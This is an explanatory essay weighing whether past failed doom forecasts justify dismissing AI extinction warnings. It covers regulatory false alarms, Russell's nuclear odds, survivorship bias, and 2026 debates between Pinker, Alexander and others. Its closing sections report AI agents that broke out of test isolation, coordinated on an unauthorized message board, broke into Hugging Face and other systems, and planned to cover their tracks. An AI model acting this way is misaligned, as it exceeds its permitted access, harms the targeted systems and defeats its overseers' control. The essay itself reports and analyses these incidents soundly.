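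Alexander criticized a weak version of the argument that rests on one example, whereas Bailey's book gives dozens. But Bailey also searched specifically for failed forecasts. In 2025 some defenders of the AI warnings listed old fears that had come true, such as the fear that new media would weaken people's memories. Critics rightly objected that this was cherry-picking too, and that only unbiased data could show whether people exaggerate new dangers. A fair test would collect warnings from a fixed set of sources before anyone looked at the outcomes.

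The nearest thing to an audit comes from environmental and health regulation. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that somebody had called a needless regulatory scare. The European Environment Agency published a fuller account, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in 2013. The researchers found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts, and most came from the works of four critics. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science had shown, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk did not exist. For each case, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, then for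 journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, global warming |
| Jury still out | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
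| False positive | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu in 1976 |

The other two false positives were food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner list Bailey's 2002 collection among the works that allege excessive regulation. Global warming is in the table because two books from the 1990s dismissed it. Bailey also dismissed it until 2005.

There were more than four false alarms in the ordinary sense. The vaccine scare was plainly one, and it led parents to refuse vaccination, but it failed the first test because no government restricted the vaccine. Some of the undecided cases have also become clearer. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating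 regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

The 88 cases are also a sample of alleged false alarms rather than of all warnings, so they cannot support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between". They do show that catalogues of false alarms are unreliable. Even if Cox were right to dispute half of the 28 risks classed as real, the critics would have dismissed fourteen real dangers.

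The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can do harm even when raising it was not foolish. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection before officials suspended the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases of the disease, six of them fatal. The flu epidemic never came. Experts had expected one partly on the grounds that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so an argument from a base rate helped produce the false alarm.

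### Scoring Bertrand Russell

Of Bailey's four examples in 2023, only Bertrand Russell's forecast includes odds, so it can be scored. According to an Associated Press report in the International Socialist Review (1958), Russell gave humanity an even chance of existing in forty years. When a correspondent took this to mean that extinction was likely, Russell (1959) replied that he had called the chances even. He was more pessimistic in the interview in Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963), a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, where he put the odds at "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century.

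The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Russell gave extinction a probability of 0.75 and it did not happen, so his forecast scores 0.75 squared, or 0.56. His earlier even odds score 0.25.

Russell did badly, but a single outcome settles little, because he gave survival a one in four chance. For example, a reader in 1963 might have trusted Russell's odds as much as those of an optimist who put extinction at 1 percent. Survival was 25 percent likely on Russell's view and 99 percent likely on the optimist's, so it favored the optimist by about four to one. By 2000, the reader's confidence in Russell should have fallen from 50 percent to 20 percent.

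There are better reasons to think that Russell exaggerated. In October 1961 he warned a rally in London that anyone there would need luck to survive another year, and Playboy opened the interview by reminding him of it. He estimated that a nuclear war would kill at least half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Britain and Western Europe, which is far short of extinction. But he was arguing for changes in policy, and within months of the interview America and Russia had set up a hotline and signed a partial test ban, though nobody knows how much those steps reduced the danger.

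### What survival proves

If Russell had been right, nobody would have survived to record his success. This is a survivorship effect, because people can only observe a past in which humanity did not go extinct. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, warned against inferring from humanity's survival that cosmic disasters are rare. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people systematically underestimate how often such disasters happen. Cold Button Issues applied the point to failed prophecies in the blog post *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, writing that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

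The best reply is Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether we could easily have had different evidence. People are more likely to be alive today if the risk was low than if it was high, so their survival is evidence that it was low. Thomas applies this to eruptions that could end all life. Survivors will tend to find fewer past eruptions than the true rate would suggest, which by itself would call for a higher estimate, but their survival also favours a low rate. The two effects cancel out, so survivors can estimate the rate by counting past eruptions, just as they would estimate a coin's bias by counting heads.

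Thomas's argument is convincing, so the evidence against Russell stands. The survivorship effect doesn't help Ehrlich either, because plenty of people would have survived to record the famines he predicted.

But survival is evidence only about dangers that people have lived through. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) put an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. They checked whether survivorship bias could undermine the result, using models in which humans need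 time to become capable of science. In the simplest of these, the bounds changed by less than a factor of two, because people who survived a very dangerous world long enough to do science would usually have developed it early, and would see only a short history behind them. The result fails if science always takes a fixed and very long time to develop, which they thought implausible.

They add that nobody can give a similar guarantee for dangers that our ancestors did not face. The same formula gives a much weaker limit when the record of survival is short. Applied to the 81 years since 1945, with the looser standard behind the figure of 1 in 87,000, it rules out only an annual risk of extinction from nuclear weapons above about 3 percent. It gives no limit for superintelligence, because there are no years of survival to count.

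### Disasters that people averted

People prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. The ozone warning is one example, so it shouldn't count as a failed forecast. NASA scientists later calculated that, without the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

The millennium bug is more debatable. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in January 2000 they might have read the year as 1900. Programmers had been working on the problem for years before the public heard of it. Governments spent billions, and Russia and the United States cooperated so that faults in their missile warning systems would not start a war. Very little went wrong. Sceptics say that countries that made little effort also had few problems. Defenders of the repair work reply that those countries had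 fewer computers and used software that other people had already fixed. Both sides may be partly right, since the fault was real even if the wilder predictions were wrong.

Averted disasters change the base rate if the question is whether to take a warning seriously. If five of the forty failed forecasts in the earlier illustration concerned real dangers that people prevented, then by Laplace's rule the chance that the next warning is about a real danger is 6/42, or 14 percent, even though none of the forty disasters happened. Any failed forecaster can claim that his warning prevented a disaster, so we need separate evidence that the danger was real. The ozone scientists had measurements, and an engineer could test for the millennium bug by setting a computer's clock forward.

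These successes are not very reassuring about AI, because in both cases people knew how to fix the problem, by replacing some chemicals or correcting some code. Nobody has an agreed method for keeping a superintelligence under control, or a safe way to rehearse with one.

### Warnings repeated at every step

Critics also accuse AI researchers of a bad record of their own. At the conference where Guo spoke, the journalist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended. Critics elsewhere complained that people had worried about models trained with 10^23 operations, then 10^24, then 10^25, and that all of them had proved harmless.

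Alexander answered this in a second post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) released in December. He imagined a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500. The patient now calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander argued that if something will eventually happen, saying it might happen now is not a failed prediction.

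Much of what critics call crying wolf was caution rather than prediction. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misuse such as disinformation, but it had not predicted a catastrophe. The 2023 pause letter gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that year that AI smarter than humans might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Critics seldom cite a failed forecast that gave a date for an AI catastrophe.

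But Alexander's example assumes what is in dispute. A large enough dose of any drug will kill, and nobody has shown that the same is true of AI. The doctor should also have learned something from each safe dose. Suppose that in 2023 someone put the probability of an AI catastrophe within twenty years at 20 percent, spread evenly over the period. After three safe years the probability should be 17.5 percent, and after ten it should be 11 percent. It should fall more slowly if the risk is concentrated in the later years, when the systems are stronger. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates, so he never has to lower his estimate as safe years pass, but he also cannot earn credit for accuracy while the world survives.

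## The argument in 2026: new warnings, AI incidents and replies

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, the writer Ben Landau-Taylor tries to explain why people so often expect technology to destroy civilization. He points out that this fear is fairly recent. Hardly anyone had it during the Industrial Revolution, and the public took little notice when some Victorian intellectuals worried that industry would collapse once the coal ran out. The fear became popular only after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through aerial bombing.

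Landau-Taylor thinks the popular fears since then have followed a similar course. Intellectuals describe something that would be fatal if taken to its extreme, such as covering the whole Earth in radioactive cobalt. Some of them then write a vivid account of how it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists spread the story without its caveats. After twenty or thirty years people get tired of waiting and lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the argument. On AI, he objects most to the jump from saying a catastrophe is possible to saying it is close. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra based a long 2020 forecast on a path to powerful AI that she called "relatively unrealistic" but used because it was simpler to analyse.

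This pattern is a reason to give less weight to how many people believe a forecast, but Landau-Taylor says each forecast still needs judging on its technical merits. Baldwin's forecast is also a poor example of a failure, because he was right to expect mass death. By Landau-Taylor's own figures, the Second World War killed about seven percent of Europe's people. He makes a fair point about technology when he notes that the Thirty Years' War killed a similar share with pikes and muskets.

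### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

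Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied the same day, agreeing with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Coxon soon appeared on cable news. Elon Musk and others called the warnings a "psyop", meaning a staged scare. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks, and thought Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies believed. In Reason, Robby Soave asked how Hubinger had arrived at 10 percent. The question is reasonable because Hubinger gave no calculation, but people who put the risk near zero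 seldom give one either.

The new warnings also came with dates, which earlier ones mostly lacked. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that by November 2027 AI misalignment would prevent people from going about life normally. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the full statement, which covers death and enslavement but also collateral damage such as a major war.

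### Replies from the record

Within two days, Issues & Insights' editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) repeated the argument from failed forecasts. It listed Coxon's warning alongside one from the climate activist Greta Thunberg, Ehrlich's 1970 famine forecast, President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning about oil, and nuclear winter. The editorial board's stated reason for dismissing Coxon was this record of past predictions. The board wrote that it would be concerned about AI "if we hadn't heard countless predictions" of this kind.

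Of these examples, only Ehrlich's is a clear failure. Carter said that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s if consumption kept growing at 5 percent a year. Consumption did not keep growing that fast, and companies found more oil, as Bailey's theory would predict. Thunberg was passing on a warning attributed to a scientist, and its five years were the deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not the date of extinction. Forecasts of nuclear winter depend on a nuclear war that has not happened. The editors also made Coxon's claim stronger in their opening, where they have him say flatly that AI "can" kill everyone by the end of the decade, although they quote him accurately further down.

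The political scientist John Mueller chose better cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), which relies mainly on failed forecasts of war, including Baldwin's. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the best-known scholars of international politics, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. His forecast is closer to the AI warnings than a famine forecast is, because he was an expert on his subject and the weapons he feared were real. Its failure is a good reason to distrust experts who call a catastrophe inevitable.

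But Mueller also agrees with a New York Times editorial that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If restraint helped prevent nuclear war, the warnings may have been useful, and warnings about AI might be too.

Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10 percent risk can boast of having been "90 percent right". He is correct that survival would hardly count against them. Hubinger would have thought survival about 90 percent likely, and a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1 percent would have thought it 99.9 percent likely, so survival would favour the sceptic's estimate by only about 1.1 to one. The same is true of any low probability, such as a forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain. We judge weather forecasters over many days, and could judge Shlegeris in a similar way if he repeated his estimate. Someone who gave a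 20 percent risk every year for five years should expect all five to pass safely only about a third of the time.

*Is AI doomsday another bust?*, by Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the record of failed doom forecasts only as an opening. It mentions Thunberg and the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in 2012, then turns to policy. Hyden argues that AI companies should regulate themselves, and that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development would let China take the lead. His argument does not require the warnings to be false, since companies would have little reason to restrain themselves if there were no danger. But it is weakened by his own report that some industry leaders were asking for government rules, since they evidently doubted that voluntary restraint would be enough.

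In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) also writes mainly about law. He argues that there is no "one" AI, only a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine, communications and defence, so existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers. Covid is an awkward example of a false alarm, because it killed at least seven million people and the dispute was over how governments should have responded. Lind's approach is sensible for most harms from AI. But courts and prosecutors usually act after somebody has been hurt, so his approach, like Bailey's trial and error, relies on people surviving the first serious harm.

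Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes their predictions less reliable. Such predictions are a more relevant reference class than forecasts about food or oil. The class includes Peter Voss, who in 2007 expected human-level AI within ten years, but it also needs to include people who underestimated progress.

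In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) makes the usual comparison of AI forecasts to *The Population Bomb* and the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, because charts and simulations made them all look objective. But he then calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", since their writers take them from the plans of engineers and executives who have trillions of dollars to spend.

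This is a serious problem for the argument from failed forecasts, although Recht is not sympathetic to the forecasters. Nobody was trying to bring about Ehrlich's famine, and as food became scarce, farmers and governments had strong reasons to prevent it. AI companies, however, are trying to build superintelligence, and their money and effort make that part of the forecast more likely to come true, even if no company intends the catastrophe that the forecast says will follow.

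### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The longest exchange was between Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who had doubted AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On September 20 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward quick put-downs rather than truth. He accepted that bets can be useful but thought they should be about verifiable predictions. He also stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios were preposterous, including the story of an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

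Pinker first argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He thinks the forecasters instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to superintelligence and ends in perfect knowledge.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the right definition of intelligence, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He points out that mental abilities tend to go together in humans, rats and primates, and that the same is true of AI, where the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will stop just short of human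 ability.

Alexander also turned the argument from failed forecasts against Pinker. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better. In 2022 the two men discussed why GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted larger models would manage it, and Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could do such sums easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

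Alexander looked for an opponent's mistakes, so his list is no fairer a sample than Bailey's. But it is more relevant, because Pinker's doubts in those years came from the theory of intelligence he still uses. Pinker's theory has therefore been a poor guide to what AI can do. It might still be right about the danger, since an AI could become far more capable without harming anyone. Alexander's evidence that abilities rise together also does not fully answer the point about experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

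Pinker replied on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026). The title comes from Tom Lehrer's 1959 song about nuclear war, but the essay is mainly about intelligence, rationality and the difference between AI safety and AI doom. It begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that 2027 was "about six weeks from now" and was the authors' most likely year, which makes it sound like the date of doomsday. In the passage he quotes, however, the killing happens in mid-2030. The authors had named 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. If everyone is alive in January 2028, therefore, no doom forecast in *AI 2027* will have failed.

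Pinker also attacks Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, which has ranged from one in five to one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, he calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". Pinker argues that we are protected because AI relies on people for chips and electricity, whereas Alexander thinks people will hand over control to it. Robbins points out that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They disagree much more about extinction than about what to do now.

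### Agents that broke out of their tests

In his 2023 article, Bailey reassured readers that GPT-4 only reasoned when prompted, and he included Robin Hanson's advice to wait for failures before designing controls. Both points look different after the summer of 2026.

AI companies now build agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and can use other computers to do so. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published a much fuller account in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Futrelle (2026)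 adds in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that they planned how to cover up what they had done.

Anthropic described four break-ins by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems they entered were real, though it found no attempt to hide anything. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group, counted 1,664 real-world incidents of lost control in 2026, a figure that Steven Greenhut cites in *Reason*. Such a count is a poor measure of severity, and it will tend to grow as more people use AI and report problems.

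Bailey's description of GPT-4 is therefore no longer a reason for calm. People gave the OpenAI agents their task, but nobody asked the agents to organize themselves or attack another company. Hanson's advice also no longer fully applies, because some of the failures have now appeared. By his own reasoning, people can start designing controls for them, such as better isolation for agents during tests. This is far from enough to justify a moratorium, which Bailey also opposed on other grounds.

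### What the incidents are evidence for

A base rate is most useful when we know little about the case at hand. Before 2026, someone who doubted that AI agents would act against their makers' wishes could point to a long history of exaggerated fears about machines. That history hardly matters any more for this particular claim, because AI agents have now acted against their makers' wishes several times.

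Extinction requires more steps than that. Suppose that in 2023 someone saw a 20 percent chance that agents would break out of their makers' control and into real systems, a 10 percent chance that people would then be unable to stop a later, stronger version, and a 10 percent chance that this version would then kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 percent chance of extinction. The first step has now happened, so the estimate rises to 1 percent, but it still depends on two probabilities that nobody has measured.

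Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, wrote that the Hugging Face incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She was reporting an impression, and there is no scale for measuring that distance. Her other remark, that future agents could cover their tracks better, is more useful because, if she is right, a lack of visible incidents in later years would not prove that the problem had gone away.

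Sceptics can reasonably read the same events as good news. Korman's *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) treats an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal as an ordinary security danger that the companies have made worse by fixating on a godlike machine. On this view, companies and outside researchers found real faults while the damage was still limited, and can now fix them. Bailey recommended this process in 2023. Greenhut similarly wants people to manage AI's harms and keep its benefits. But he also says that regulators cannot control systems whose workings even their creators do not understand, which is at least as good a reason to worry about the systems as to doubt the regulators.

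Trial and error worked in 2026, but slowly. The first account of the Hugging Face attack greatly understated its size. Outside researchers uncovered another attack, on a widely used store of software code, before OpenAI confirmed it. The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government only heard about it in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The agents did limited harm during these delays, but a similar delay could matter much more with agents that hide better and can do more damage. The sceptics' case will be stronger if break-ins become rarer as agents become more capable, provided that investigators have enough access to notice the ones that still happen.
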